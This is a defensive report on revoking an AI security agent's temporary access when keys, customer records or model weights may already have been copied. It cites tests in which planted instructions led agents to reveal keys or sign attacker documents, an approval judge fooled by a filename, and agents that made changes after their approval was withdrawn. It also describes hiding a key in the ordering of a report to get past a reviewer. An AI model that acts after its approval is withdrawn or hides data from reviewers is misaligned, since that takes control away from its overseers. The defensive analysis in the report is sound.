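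A contract can support the certificate. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a contract with a processor must require the processor to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires the processor to keep it, and to let the controller carry out audits. A company that hosts its agent's model with an outside developer can therefore ask in advance how long the developer keeps requests, and arrange to check the answer through an audit. A contract binds only its parties, so if the developer's logs leak to a stranger, the company has a claim against the developer but no agreement with the stranger.

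Depending on the country, a judge can order a holder to hand over or delete the data, forbid the holder to use or publish it, and let an expert search the holder's disks. A judge may also order a hosting provider to reveal who opened an account, which can identify an unknown holder. The threat of fines or prison makes these orders much stronger than a request, especially against a competitor with offices and products to lose. They are weak against a thief who is anonymous or lives in a country that will not enforce them. An expert can also search only the disks that the holder discloses or the expert finds.

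An order not to use the data can matter more than an order to delete it. A competitor that still has the customer table on a forgotten backup does little harm if it is afraid to contact those customers.

### Why nobody can switch off a stolen model

A company can cut off a customer who uses its model through an online service, because every question passes through the company's servers. The weights are numbers in a file, and someone with a copy can run the model on their own computer without the company's servers or permission. The company could distribute its software with a licence check that contacts its servers, but a thief who controls the computer can remove the check or use different software.

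Owners also cannot take back the abilities that copied weights give to whoever holds them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could reproduce the model's abilities without doing any of the research, remove its safeguards and pass an unrestricted version to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to those that developers publish, but notes that a thief's version may come without any of the mitigations. It also reports no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. Predictions about what happens after a theft therefore rest on experience with published models, though a thief who wants to keep an advantage may behave quite differently from a developer who wants users.

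To run the model at a normal speed, the holder needs enough AI chips to keep the weights in their fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, just enough for the company's 1 TB of weights and some working space. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the holder can round the weights to 4 bits and shrink the file to 250 GB. The model then fits on two H200s, but its answers are somewhat worse.

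A computer with too little fast memory can still run the model, but slowly. If it reads the weights from a disk at 10 GB per second, it takes 100 seconds to read 1 TB. A model that uses all its weights for every token would then need about 14 hours to produce a 500-token answer. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token and would be faster. A thief might accept such delays for a few valuable answers, but could not run a business at that speed.

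The thief also needs a description of how the weights fit together and the table that converts text into tokens. If the agent copied only the weight files, the thief would have to reconstruct the rest. This is easier if the company used a standard design, because the names and sizes of the blocks of weights reveal much of it. If the thief rents hardware, the cloud provider can close the account if somebody recognises the model, but this isn't possible if the thief owns the hardware.

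The copy loses value over time, though unevenly. The commercial advantage lasts only until other people can get an equally good model cheaply. If a free model of the same quality appears after a year, a thief who needed three months to set up the stolen one has a nine-month advantage. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage, but the thief gets the finished model, not necessarily the methods for making the next one. The owner can start to rebuild its lead with its next release, but the thief can train the copy further or use its answers to train a smaller model.

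A copied model does not lose any of its capabilities over time. If it can help somebody find flaws in software, it can still do so in five years. It becomes less dangerous only if defenders have fixed those flaws or have better models by then. If the model can help with something harder to defend against, its owner should not expect newer models to solve the problem.

If model weights are stolen, the company can partly protect its own service by moving customers to a differently trained model. A thief with the weights can privately test millions of prompts to find ones that get past the model's safeguards, then use them on the company's public version. Many of those attacks would fail against the new model. Switching models is the closest equivalent to replacing a leaked key, but it protects only the company's service, and training a new model takes far longer than issuing a new key.

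Work on weight security has concentrated on prevention because the consequences of failure are serious. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways of attacking weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that protection still varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers.

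### Remedies for each kind of copy

The times below are rough estimates for a company that already knows what the agent read.

| Kind of copy | Best remedy | Speed | What it depends on | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login key or password | Disable and replace it | Minutes to hours, or longer if many programs use it | A complete list of the systems that accept it | Tokens and accounts made with it, and data already taken |
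| Software signing key | Make customers' computers reject it | Days to months | Every computer receiving the update | Computers that never update, and forged software already installed |
| Data that someone can replace or that expires | Reset it, or wait | Minutes for a password, years for an address | The bank, customer or company making the change | Whatever the thief did before the change |
| Lasting personal facts | Warn the people affected, remove public copies, and stop accepting the facts as proof of identity | Hours to days for a first warning, months for a court case | Knowing who is affected and who holds the copy | A true record that unknown holders can keep for good |
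| Model weights | Pursue known holders in court, and replace the company's public version | Months or more | Identifying the holder, and a court with power over him | A working model for anyone with enough hardware |

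## Can data be used without handing over a copy?

Data can often be used without handing over a copy, because the agent in the four-hour example needs answers and actions more than files. If a program under the company's control keeps the data and returns only results, each use requires a new request. Ending the agent's access then also ends its use of the data, except for what the results already contained, which may still be a lot.

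### A service that signs without revealing the key

The company can generate its signing key inside a hardware module, a device that signs whatever it receives but has no command for exporting the key. The agent sends the module a software update and gets back a signature. No server holds a key file, so an agent searching every server for an intruder finds no key to copy.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this with three models that tended to follow instructions planted in the text they read. When the signing key was in an ordinary file, the planted instructions made the agents reveal it in 22.2% of 36 trials. Agents could not reveal the key once it was moved into a hardware module. But when the hardware was the only protection, they still signed the attacker's document instead of the right one in 22.2% of 72 trials. The module checks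 that a request comes from a valid session but doesn't check whether the company wanted that document signed.

If the company knows in advance what it wants signed, it can register a hash of the exact document before the agent starts, and the service rejects anything else. In the tests, this stopped every substitution. If the company doesn't know in advance, the service has to ask a person. Sambrook and Sovio also tried having a language model judge each request. It caught every substitute with an unrelated name, but approved the substitute in all 60 trials when they named it "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". *Agent Authenticator* (2026) also proposes hardware-held keys and human approval of individual actions.

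Signatures the agent has already obtained keep working. A customer's computer checks a signature with the public key and never contacts the hardware module, so a malicious update signed at 15:59 still passes the check at 16:01. A cap on signatures, such as the 15 per session in the tests, at least limits how many the company has to look for.

The Dutch company DigiNotar, which issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, had this problem in 2011. Its keys were in a hardware module that staff activated with smartcards, but according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the company had no records of when the cards were used. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that investigators found 531 false certificates, one of which an attacker used to intercept the Google traffic of users in Iran. The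 intruder had also altered log files, and SecurityWeek reports that more false certificates might still exist. The Dutch government withdrew trust from all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones.

A similar design works for login keys. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the agent asks a local program called a broker to make a particular request to an outside service. The broker checks the destination and content, adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply. The agent has only a handle that the owner can revoke. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar program that runs beside each agent in a healthcare company.

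When Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal a web service's key, the agents that had the key revealed it in every trial, while those using the broker never did. The broker added only about 0.15 milliseconds per web request. The tests provide less evidence on whether the broker prevents misuse of a key, because no agent managed an unauthorised request even without the broker. The design assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the broker's machine. An agent hunting an intruder might have those rights, so the company should exclude that machine from the grant.

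### A service that answers questions

The company could let the agent ask questions about the customer table instead of reading its rows, much as the main agent in APPA receives only a yes or no from a branch.

An agent that asks ten yes-or-no questions per second could collect 144,000 bits of answers in four hours. That is only 18 kB of a 2 GB table, but enough for more than 4,000 phone numbers at 34 bits each. A limit of 100 questions would reduce this to two phone numbers.

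Answers about groups can also reveal facts about individuals. Suppose the agent asks how many customers in a town have overdue bills, and the answer is 312. It then asks the same question but excludes people born on 3 May 1971, and the answer is 311. If only one customer in the town was born on that date, she has an overdue bill. A rule against questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large.

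One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. It ensures that including or removing any one customer changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, where the company chooses *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, one answer can change the probabilities by about 11%. For *k* questions, the limit becomes

*e*^(*kε*).

The factor is 2.7 after ten questions and about 22,000 after 100, which is hardly any protection, so the company has to stop answering at some point. Noise also works better for counts than for investigations, because a slightly wrong phone number would be useless to the agent.

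The company can treat the weights the same way. If the agent only needs to check whether the intruder tampered with them, a service can return a 32-byte hash for the agent to compare with the hash of a clean version. If the agent needs the model's help, it can send prompts to a server that holds the weights. Someone could still train an imitation of the model on enough of its answers, but revoking the agent's access would stop it from getting more.

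### A workspace with a checked exit

Fixed questions are too restrictive if the agent doesn't yet know what it is looking for. The company could instead let it read freely in a disposable workspace:

1. The company starts a new machine with a copy of the table and no outside connection.
2. The agent works there, using a model on the same machine so that its requests do not carry data out.
3. The agent puts its report in a holding area, called an airlock.
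4. A reviewer checks the report and releases it.
5. The company deletes the machine and everything else on it.

UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers, had a controlled workspace but did not adequately check what left it. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how participants' data, with names and other direct identifiers removed, left its cloud platform and appeared for sale on a consumer website. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* points out that most secure workspaces for health data use airlocks to check outputs, and that UK Biobank had lagged behind.

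Xtalks reports that UK Biobank suspended access for the three institutions that had received the data. This could only prevent further copying. According to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, UK Biobank also limited file sizes, began monitoring exports daily, and expected an automated checking system around the end of 2026. A limit on each file is weak without a limit on the total. At 10 MB per file, for example, someone could export the 2 GB customer table in 200 files.

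A reviewer can also approve a report that contains hidden data. Suppose the agent's report lists 58 suspicious logins, and every entry is correct. The list can be ordered in 58! ways, which is more than 2^256, so the order alone can encode a 256-bit signing key. The reviewer can remove the hidden key by sorting the entries by time, but the agent could also hide data in its choice of words or in the last digits of its figures. A trained model is even harder to review, because it may have memorised rows of the table in a form no reviewer can read.

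### Keys that only approved code can get

In the first three designs, the data stays on machines that the company controls. A hardware enclave can protect data on somebody else's machine. It is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates, so that the machine's administrator cannot read it. To run a model in another company's data centre, the owner could proceed as follows:

1. It stores the encrypted weights there but keeps the key.
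2. The processor loads a program into an enclave and calculates a hash of the program's code.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret built into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
4. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both are correct, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The program decrypts the weights and answers prompts.

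The owner ends access by telling its server not to release the key again. A program already running still has the key, so the owner should approve only programs that erase it unless the server renews permission, say every ten minutes. If the owner withdraws permission at 16:00, use ends by 16:10. The encrypted weights may remain on the data centre's disks for years, but nobody there can run them.

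This depends on the hardware. In 2018, Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack that read the memory of Intel's enclaves and extracted the keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary program look like an approved one, so the owner's server would send it the decryption key. Intel released fixes, but they could not recall any data already taken. An administrator may also learn something from the timing of an enclave's work or which parts of memory it uses.

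Approving an agent in this way is harder than approving a fixed program. The hash shows which code is running, but an agent's actions also depend on the text it reads. An approved agent could still follow an instruction planted in a file and put the customer table in its output.

The four designs suit the three items differently:

| Design | Signing key | Customer table | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
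| Signing service | Signs approved updates | Can sign the table to expose tampering, but cannot search it | Can sign them to expose tampering, but cannot run them |
| Query service | Can report when someone last used the key | Answers narrow questions | Answers prompts, or returns a hash |
| Reviewed workspace | No good reason to load the key | Allows a free search, with a checked report | Allows tests of the model, with checked results |
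| Enclave | Can act as a signing service | Runs an approved search on an outside machine | Runs the model on an outside machine |

### Destroying the key instead of the copies

If an owner encrypted its data and has the only key, it can make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key, including copies it can't find.

Suppose the company stores the customer table only in encrypted form, and a separate service decrypts individual rows for the agent. While the agent has elevated access, it copies the encrypted file to an outside server, and that night's backup makes another copy. The company then re-encrypts its working copy under a new key and destroys the old key. Both of those other copies are now useless, even if the company doesn't know they exist, because a thief would have to guess a 256-bit key to read them.

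Making encrypted data unreadable by deleting the key requires knowing where every copy of the key is. If an administrator saved it in a password manager, or a backup includes it, the data is still recoverable. With encryption, 32 bytes have to be controlled instead of 2 GB, which is easier if the key never leaves a hardware module but harder if somebody has read it.

Suppose the agent asked the service to decrypt 412 rows and saved the results in a help-desk ticket. Destroying the key doesn't affect the ticket, because nobody needs a key to read it. The other rows are safe, so the company loses 412 rows instead of the whole table. If the agent decrypted the whole table and saved it, destroying the key achieves nothing. Quantum certified deletion also works only if the holder has not yet been able to read the data.

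### Keys that follow an agent's notes

Agent memory complicates this because the model keeps writing new notes from old ones. If each note has its own independent key, destroying the key to row 17 leaves a summary of row 17 readable. Ameur and colleagues designed a scheme called LinEra that makes a note's key depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note:

*k*(note) = *H*(*k*₁, …, *k*ₘ, *r*).

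Here *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of the items in the context window, *r* is a secret value for the new note, and *H* is a function that combines them into one key. Nobody can calculate that key if any of the inputs is missing. Losing the key to row 17 therefore makes the summary and any later note based on it unreadable.

LinEra calculates the original items' keys and the values of *r* from one master secret. To forget an item, it replaces the master secret with a version that can produce every value except that item's. The secret works like a tree with a value at the end of each branch. LinEra deletes the path to one value and keeps the branches beside it, which adds at most 32 small entries to the secret.

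The scheme worked in tests on memory written by a model with 7 billion parameters. After requests to forget 71 planted secrets, an attacker with every file and the current keys could still recover 70 with ordinary deletion and 67 when each item had an independent key. The attacker recovered none with LinEra and the cautious rule that counts everything in the context window.

The proof assumes that the attacker did not get the master secret before the deletion. The attacker may have every encrypted file ever stored, including those in backups, but an old backup of the master secret would defeat the scheme. The software must also record all of the model's input. LinEra does not protect the contents of working memory at the moment of deletion, facts the model learned in training, or facts repeated in another message. The structure of the notes also remains visible, so the attacker can see how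 many notes were based on a deleted item.

Forgetting an item took little computing time, about nine milliseconds in a store of a million items. The larger problem is losing notes that merely shared a context window with the deleted item. When the model wrote its notes from whole sessions, forgetting 1% of messages cut its score from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 on questions it should still have been able to answer. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9. When the model wrote notes from four messages at a time, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

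### Re-encrypting now or at the next change

Some companies store encrypted files where anyone can download them and control access only by handing out keys. With no software to block a read, the company has to change the keys when it changes permissions. Liu, Michalas and Warinschi show in *Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control, Reconsidered* that frequent changes inherently take a lot of work, since any change may force the company to issue new keys and re-encrypt files.

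Another requirement, called past confidentiality, protects old versions of a file from someone whose access begins later. Despite its name, it does not protect data from someone whose access has ended. Suppose a file contained a password on Monday, and an employee removed the password that evening. The agent saved the encrypted Monday version during its ordinary work, and on Tuesday the company gives the agent elevated access and the file's key. If the same key opens both versions, the agent can read the password, although it never had permission to read the file while the password was there.

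The formal test is a game. The attacker supplies two messages of equal length, and the system encrypts one of them, chosen at random. After someone overwrites that message, the attacker may take over a user who has access to the file's new contents. The system passes if

|Pr[the attacker guesses which message it was] − 1/2|

is negligible. Liu and colleagues prove that this is a stricter requirement than ordinary read security, and that an earlier system with a security proof fails it. A company that elevates an agent's access can meet the requirement by using a new key for each version of a file.

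When access ends, the company can re-encrypt the files immediately or wait until somebody next changes them (lazy revocation). In *Anonymous and confidential file sharing over untrusted clouds* (2019), a revoked user can still read the old data until the next write, which uses a new key that he does not receive. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (2016) also uses lazy revocation, which spreads the work among the users who write to the files. *Analysis of Different Privacy Preserving Cloud Storage Frameworks* (2012) defends the delay on the ground that the revoked user was already allowed to read the old file.

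That argument is reasonable if the user probably read everything. It is weak for an agent that had permission to read ten million rows but opened only 412, because the old key would still open the rest. Waiting for the next write is even worse for the weights, because nobody normally edits a finished model and that write may never come. At 1 GB per second, re-encrypting the customer table takes two seconds and the weights about 17 minutes, so the company in the example has little reason to wait.

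### Earlier attempts at data that expires

In 2009, Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington published Vanish, a system meant to make messages unreadable after a set time without anyone having to delete them. It encrypted each message with a random key, split the key into pieces and scattered them across Vuze, a public file-sharing network of about a million computers. Those computers routinely discarded old entries, so after some hours too few pieces remained to rebuild the key.

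The next year, Wolchok and colleagues defeated Vanish. They joined the network under many identities and kept copying its stored entries before they expired. This let them recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages, at about a hundredth of the cost its designers had estimated. The pieces of the key were ordinary data, so anyone who received them could keep them. Vanish also did not claim to stop a recipient from saving a message while it was still readable.

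Document rights management is meant to give owners control over files they have already sent out. The file is encrypted, and approved reading software must get permission from the owner's server to open it. The software can block printing or copying, and the owner can withdraw permission later. But the software has to decrypt the document to display it. In 2016, Grothe and colleagues removed Microsoft's protection from a Word document that they had permission only to view. A reader can also photograph the screen. An AI agent can read the document only if the text is in its context window, and it can then write that text anywhere it has permission to write.

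## When is elevated access worth granting if copies persist?

Elevated access is worth granting when its expected benefit exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm the leak would do. Short grants and strict revocation reduce the chance. To reduce the harm, the company has to limit what the agent can read or be able to make a stolen copy worthless, as it can with a login key.

### What strict revocation achieves

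Portico, the reference monitor built by Santos-Grueiro, blocked all ten attempts to reuse a closed grant, as well as actions that would have had lasting effects. In six other cases, a model used its temporary access once and then, after the grant closed, received a planted instruction to use it again. The cases involved writing files, changing a code repository's records and contacting simulated outside servers. Portico blocked all six repeat attempts, while the comparison system, which never revoked access, carried out all six.

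Portico closes a grant when a trusted event occurs, such as the success of a test that the monitor itself started. The agent's own claim to have finished does not close it. The agent cannot reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new event, such as a person's approval.

This strictness makes agents less useful. On one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 of 185 under a fixed list of permitted resources. In extra runs on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 under Portico and all 42 when each grant lasted for the whole task. Some grants closed too early, and some agents did not ask for a new one. An agent searching a server for an intruder might stop halfway for the same reasons. Portico's guarantee also does not cover what the agent has already read.

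A different problem arises when an agent reads an approval, prepares a change, and makes the change after somebody has withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three AI agent products, all for faults that the makers have since fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, the agent program OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command in a different directory. The advisories confirm that such faults occur, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't establish how common the faults are.

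The proposed remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between. The same approval must also be both live and for the exact action. Suppose a manager approves a firewall change while the rules are at version 7, approves it again after they move to version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. The only live approval is now for version 7. A program that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both and wrongly make the change.

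Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models each worked through 18 tasks, and the instructions told them to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. This is how often the agents went ahead anyway:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | A tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
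| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests. Some agents could not have known about the change, but in 14 of the 36 cases without a signal, they could have found it by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14 cases and Sonnet in nine. A company should therefore tell its agent when access ends, which takes almost no effort, but should not rely on the agent to comply. No unauthorised change went through when the service itself checked the approval.

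The check is slightly weaker if one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes. The approval service issues a single-use reservation, which stays valid until it expires even if the approval is withdrawn. With a ten-second reservation issued at 15:59:55, the agent could still make the change at 16:00:04, even if the approval had been withdrawn in the meantime. Commit-time authorization also does not guarantee secrecy. Santos-Grueiro lists "information already disclosed" among the things it does not cover, and notes that controlling disclosure requires a check at the point where data goes out.

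### Stopping work that the agent has handed on

An agent can also leave pending work in other systems. Suppose the defensive agent asks a backup service at 15:50 to copy a folder at 17:00. The company revokes the agent's grant at 16:00 and shuts the agent down, but the backup service has already accepted the job.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for this:

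1. A central record retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new permissions based on it.
2. Each service that can carry out a protected action sets up a fence, after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence went up, and the company matches every message sent between services with a record of its arrival or refusal.
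4. Shared work may continue only if a separate, current grant covers it.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the old grant can cause no further protected actions, it still can, or nobody can tell. If an outside service cannot supply the necessary evidence, the third verdict applies, however long the company waits.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, merely cancelling a task did not stop an action already on its way, even though the worker acknowledged the cancellation in both runs. The action also went through when the central record retired the grant but no service had a fence. When the central record retired the grant and the service had a fence, the service refused the action, even after a restart. All 17 test cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, but no real outside provider took part, so the tests support the logic of the procedure more than its use with actual products.

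In the example, a fence at the storage service would stop the 17:00 backup. It would not affect a backup that finished at 15:55, which the procedure would record but not undo. Zhu and Wang also exclude the "erasure of information already observed".

### Why a time limit does not reduce the loss

A leak during a grant can happen in two ways. The agent may copy something out in the course of its work, for instance because it follows an instruction planted in a file. Or somebody may steal or misuse the access while it exists. The chance that the agent leaks something depends mainly on what it reads, while the chance of theft or misuse grows with time. For a short grant, the total chance is roughly

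*p* = *a* + *hT*,

where *a* is the risk from the work, *h* is the risk per hour of having the access open, and *T* is the number of hours.

Suppose *a* is 0.1%, *h* is 0.001%, and a full leak costs $50 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the two risks behave:

| Length of access | Chance of a leak | Cost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.5% | $50 million | $4.2 million |
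| Four hours | 0.104% | $50 million | $52,000 |
| One hour | 0.101% | $50 million | $50,500 |

Replacing permanent access with a four-hour grant removes almost 99% of the expected loss. Shortening the grant from four hours to one hardly reduces it further, because the agent still has to read the same files. The loss from a leak is the same in every row, since a copy made in the first minute contains as much as one made after a year.

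A time limit can prevent a copy only if copying takes longer than the limit. At 100 MB per second, the agent could copy the 2 GB customer table in 20 seconds. A one-hour grant would leave time to copy it 180 times, and no useful investigation could be done in under 20 seconds. Copying the signing key would take less than a millionth of a second. Time limits protect the model weights better, because at that speed the agent could copy only 360 GB of the 1 TB in an hour. A cap on outgoing traffic also protects the weights better than it protects the table or the key.

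### A break-even calculation

Let *B* be the value of granting the access, *L* the cost of a leak, and *p* the extra chance of a leak that the grant creates. On average, the company gains from the grant if *B* is greater than *pL*, so the break-even chance is

*p** = *B* / *L*.

Suppose the agent can contain the intruder sooner than the company's analysts could, and the time saved is worth $200,000. If a full leak costs $50 million, granting access breaks even at a 0.4% chance of a leak. If leaving the signing key and the model weights out of the grant cuts the cost of the worst leak to $5 million, the break-even chance rises to 4%.

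A narrower grant may also be less useful, because the intruder could be on a server that the agent cannot search. The table below compares the choices if the chance of a leak is 1%:

| Grant | Value | Cost of a leak | Break-even chance | Average result at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $200,000 | $50 million | 0.4% | Loses $300,000 |
| Narrow, equally useful | $200,000 | $5 million | 4% | Gains $150,000 |
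| Narrow, half as useful | $100,000 | $5 million | 2% | Gains $50,000 |

A grant with a narrower scope is better than full access here, even if it is half as useful, because narrowing the scope reduced the loss by more than it reduced the benefit.

The company can also start with the narrow grant and widen it if the agent finds nothing. It should then compare the extra benefit with the extra possible loss. If the narrow grant provides half the value, widening it adds $100,000 of value and $45 million of possible loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 0.22%. This limit is lower than the 0.4% for granting everything at once because the narrow grant has already provided half the benefit.

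*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes a way to set up such stages in advance. The company writes several emergency policies, each allowing more than the ordinary one, and decides who may activate them. If more than one active policy would allow a request, the system applies the one closest to the ordinary rules, along with any duties attached to it, such as extra logging. One level might let the defensive agent access the logs on every server, a wider one could add the customer table, and the widest could add the model weights.

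The calculation is weak because nobody knows *p*, though tests with planted instructions give a rough idea. In Sambrook and Sovio's experiments, agents with a key in an ordinary file revealed it in 22.2% of trials. If one intruder in 20 plants such an instruction, *p* is about 1.1%, which is too high for the full grant but acceptable for the narrow one. However, they chose models prone to following planted instructions, and the one in 20 is a guess.

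Past experience helps only after many grants. To be 95% confident that the chance of a leak is below 0.4%, a company would need about 750 similar grants without a leak, and would have to be sure it had noticed every leak. For a limit of 4%, it would need about 75. Because narrowing the scope of a grant raises the acceptable chance of a leak, it also makes it easier to find out whether the grant is safe enough.

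The formula treats a certain loss of $200,000 as equal to a 0.4% chance of losing $50 million. A company that could not survive a $50 million loss should require a lower chance before it grants access. Over 100 independent grants at the break-even chance, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 33%.

### The case for relying on short-lived access

Permanent access is the larger danger in most companies, and a company can remove it without judging each file. Some organisations keep a few powerful accounts permanently ready for emergencies. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with this type of access. It recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones. Several people must approve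 each request, and the security team gets an alert as soon as anyone activates the account.

A short grant works especially well for credentials. If the agent reads only login keys that the company can replace the same afternoon, copies of those keys are of little use to a thief once the company replaces them. A simple rule is also easier to follow under pressure than a detailed classification of every file.

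But the argument holds only if the company can replace whatever the agent reads, and it cannot replace a patient's diagnosis or a set of model weights. *The Data Enclave Advantage* itself combines expiry with approval and monitoring, so it does not support relying on a time limit alone.

### The case for approving every read as a permanent disclosure

Once an agent has read a file, the company may never find every copy, so its last reliable chance to keep the file secret from the agent is before the agent reads it. One rule is for the approver to ask whether the company could accept the agent, and everyone who handles the agent's data, keeping the file permanently. If it could not, the approver should deny access, even if the access would be revoked at a set time.

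Many approval schemes are less strict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would let low-risk reads proceed with logging and require the owner's renewed approval for external messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Logging alone is sensible when the agent reads an ordinary log file. But if the company judges risk by what an action does to its servers, reading the signing key will also seem low-risk.

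Health care offers a partial model. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) would limit emergency access to the smallest set of a patient's records relevant to the emergency. A doctor treating a heart attack might see the patient's heart medicines but not her psychiatric notes. Such a limit is harder to set in a search for an intruder, because nobody knows in advance which files matter.

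The main objection to having a person approve each file is the number of decisions. If the agent opens 2,000 files in four hours and the person spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes almost 17 hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also criticises prompts that only ask whether to allow an action, because the person cannot see how much authority they are granting.

In hospitals, exceptions to access rules can easily become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open patient records, and about half of 100,000 records had been opened this way. Many of these users may have had good reasons, but an override used by nearly half the staff no longer singles out emergencies for review. A workable version of the rule would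 approve access to ordinary files by category and require individual decisions only for the few files whose loss would be permanent and damaging.

### The case for letting the defender in

Refusing access can also do permanent harm. Brucker and Petritsch describe every access policy as a trade-off between the risk of revealing data and the benefit of using it, and note that a system that wrongly blocks people in an emergency can lead to deaths. In their example, only the owner of a medical record may normally change or delete it, but any user may read it in an emergency. They allow this because a doctor who cannot check a patient's medication may give the wrong drug, which cannot be undone.

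Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, similarly compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. Their form of optimistic access control divides prohibitions into core and ancillary. The system always enforces core prohibitions, which prevent disaster. Ancillary prohibitions only make it harder for an attacker to break a core one, so the system can relax them depending on history and trust. The company might make the ban on an agent reading the signing key a core prohibition and treat the limits on searching servers as ancillary.

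The case for granting access is strongest when the intruder is after the same data. The $200,000 in the break-even calculation covered only the time saved. Suppose faster containment also lowers by one percentage point the chance that the intruder steals data worth $50 million. That is worth another $500,000, and it raises the break-even chance for the full grant from 0.4% to 1.4%. A company that counted only leaks by its own agent would refuse the access and could end up more likely to lose the data.

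The benefit has to come from the agent's access to that particular data. If network logs are enough to find the intruder, giving the agent the customer table adds risk without speeding up the search. The company should also compare the agent with its best alternative, which is usually a slower analyst rather than no defence at all. An analyst with the same access could leak the data too, so only the agent's additional risk counts against it. None of this literature tested AI agents, which could read millions of patient records in an hour, far more than a doctor could.

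### Which rules are worth their cost?

The company can combine several rules, since some of them reduce the chance of a leak and others reduce its cost:

| Rule | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval for reading and for sending out | The chance that data leaves | Delayed messages |
| Second approver for small, high-value secrets | The chance of a bad grant | Delayed access |
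| Planned rotation after each emergency | The loss from copied credentials | Staff time and possible outages |
| More freedom for changes that the company can undo | The delay in containing the intruder | Mistakes that interrupt work |

**Separate approval for reading and sending.** *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes an AI system that can read posts on a social media site but is not permitted to publish them. Similarly, the defensive agent could freely search the customer table and write to the security team, but need approval to write to anyone else. If approvers caught nine out of ten leaks, a 1% chance of a leak would fall to 0.1%, low enough to justify giving the agent even the full grant. As with data labels, the company has to run the model itself or accept the model's developer as a recipient.

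Researchers have paid more attention to what AI agents can access than to what data leaves the system. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted six papers on access control for coding agents and one on controlling network egress.

Requiring a second approver suits the signing key because few tasks need the key and a leak would do serious damage. If each reviewer wrongly approves a tenth of bad requests, two independent reviewers would both approve only a hundredth. The reviewers will not be independent if they rely on the same summary, especially if the agent wrote it.

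Waiting for the second approver reduces the benefit of granting access. If the $200,000 benefit shrinks evenly to zero over four hours, a 15-minute wait costs $12,500. If a leaked signing key would cost $20 million, the wait is worthwhile when the second approver lowers the chance of a leak by more than about 0.06 percentage points. NIST's guidance on dual authorization has become less permissive. Under an older version, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require two approvers when an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety. Under the version in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, they are to consider the risk of requiring two approvers in such cases.

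Some systems for emergency access to health records have physicians confirm the access afterwards. *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) includes code that names two physicians in each emergency grant and gives them a limited time to confirm the grant after it expires. Either can confirm it, including the one who requested access. This leaves a useful record, but only after someone has read the file.

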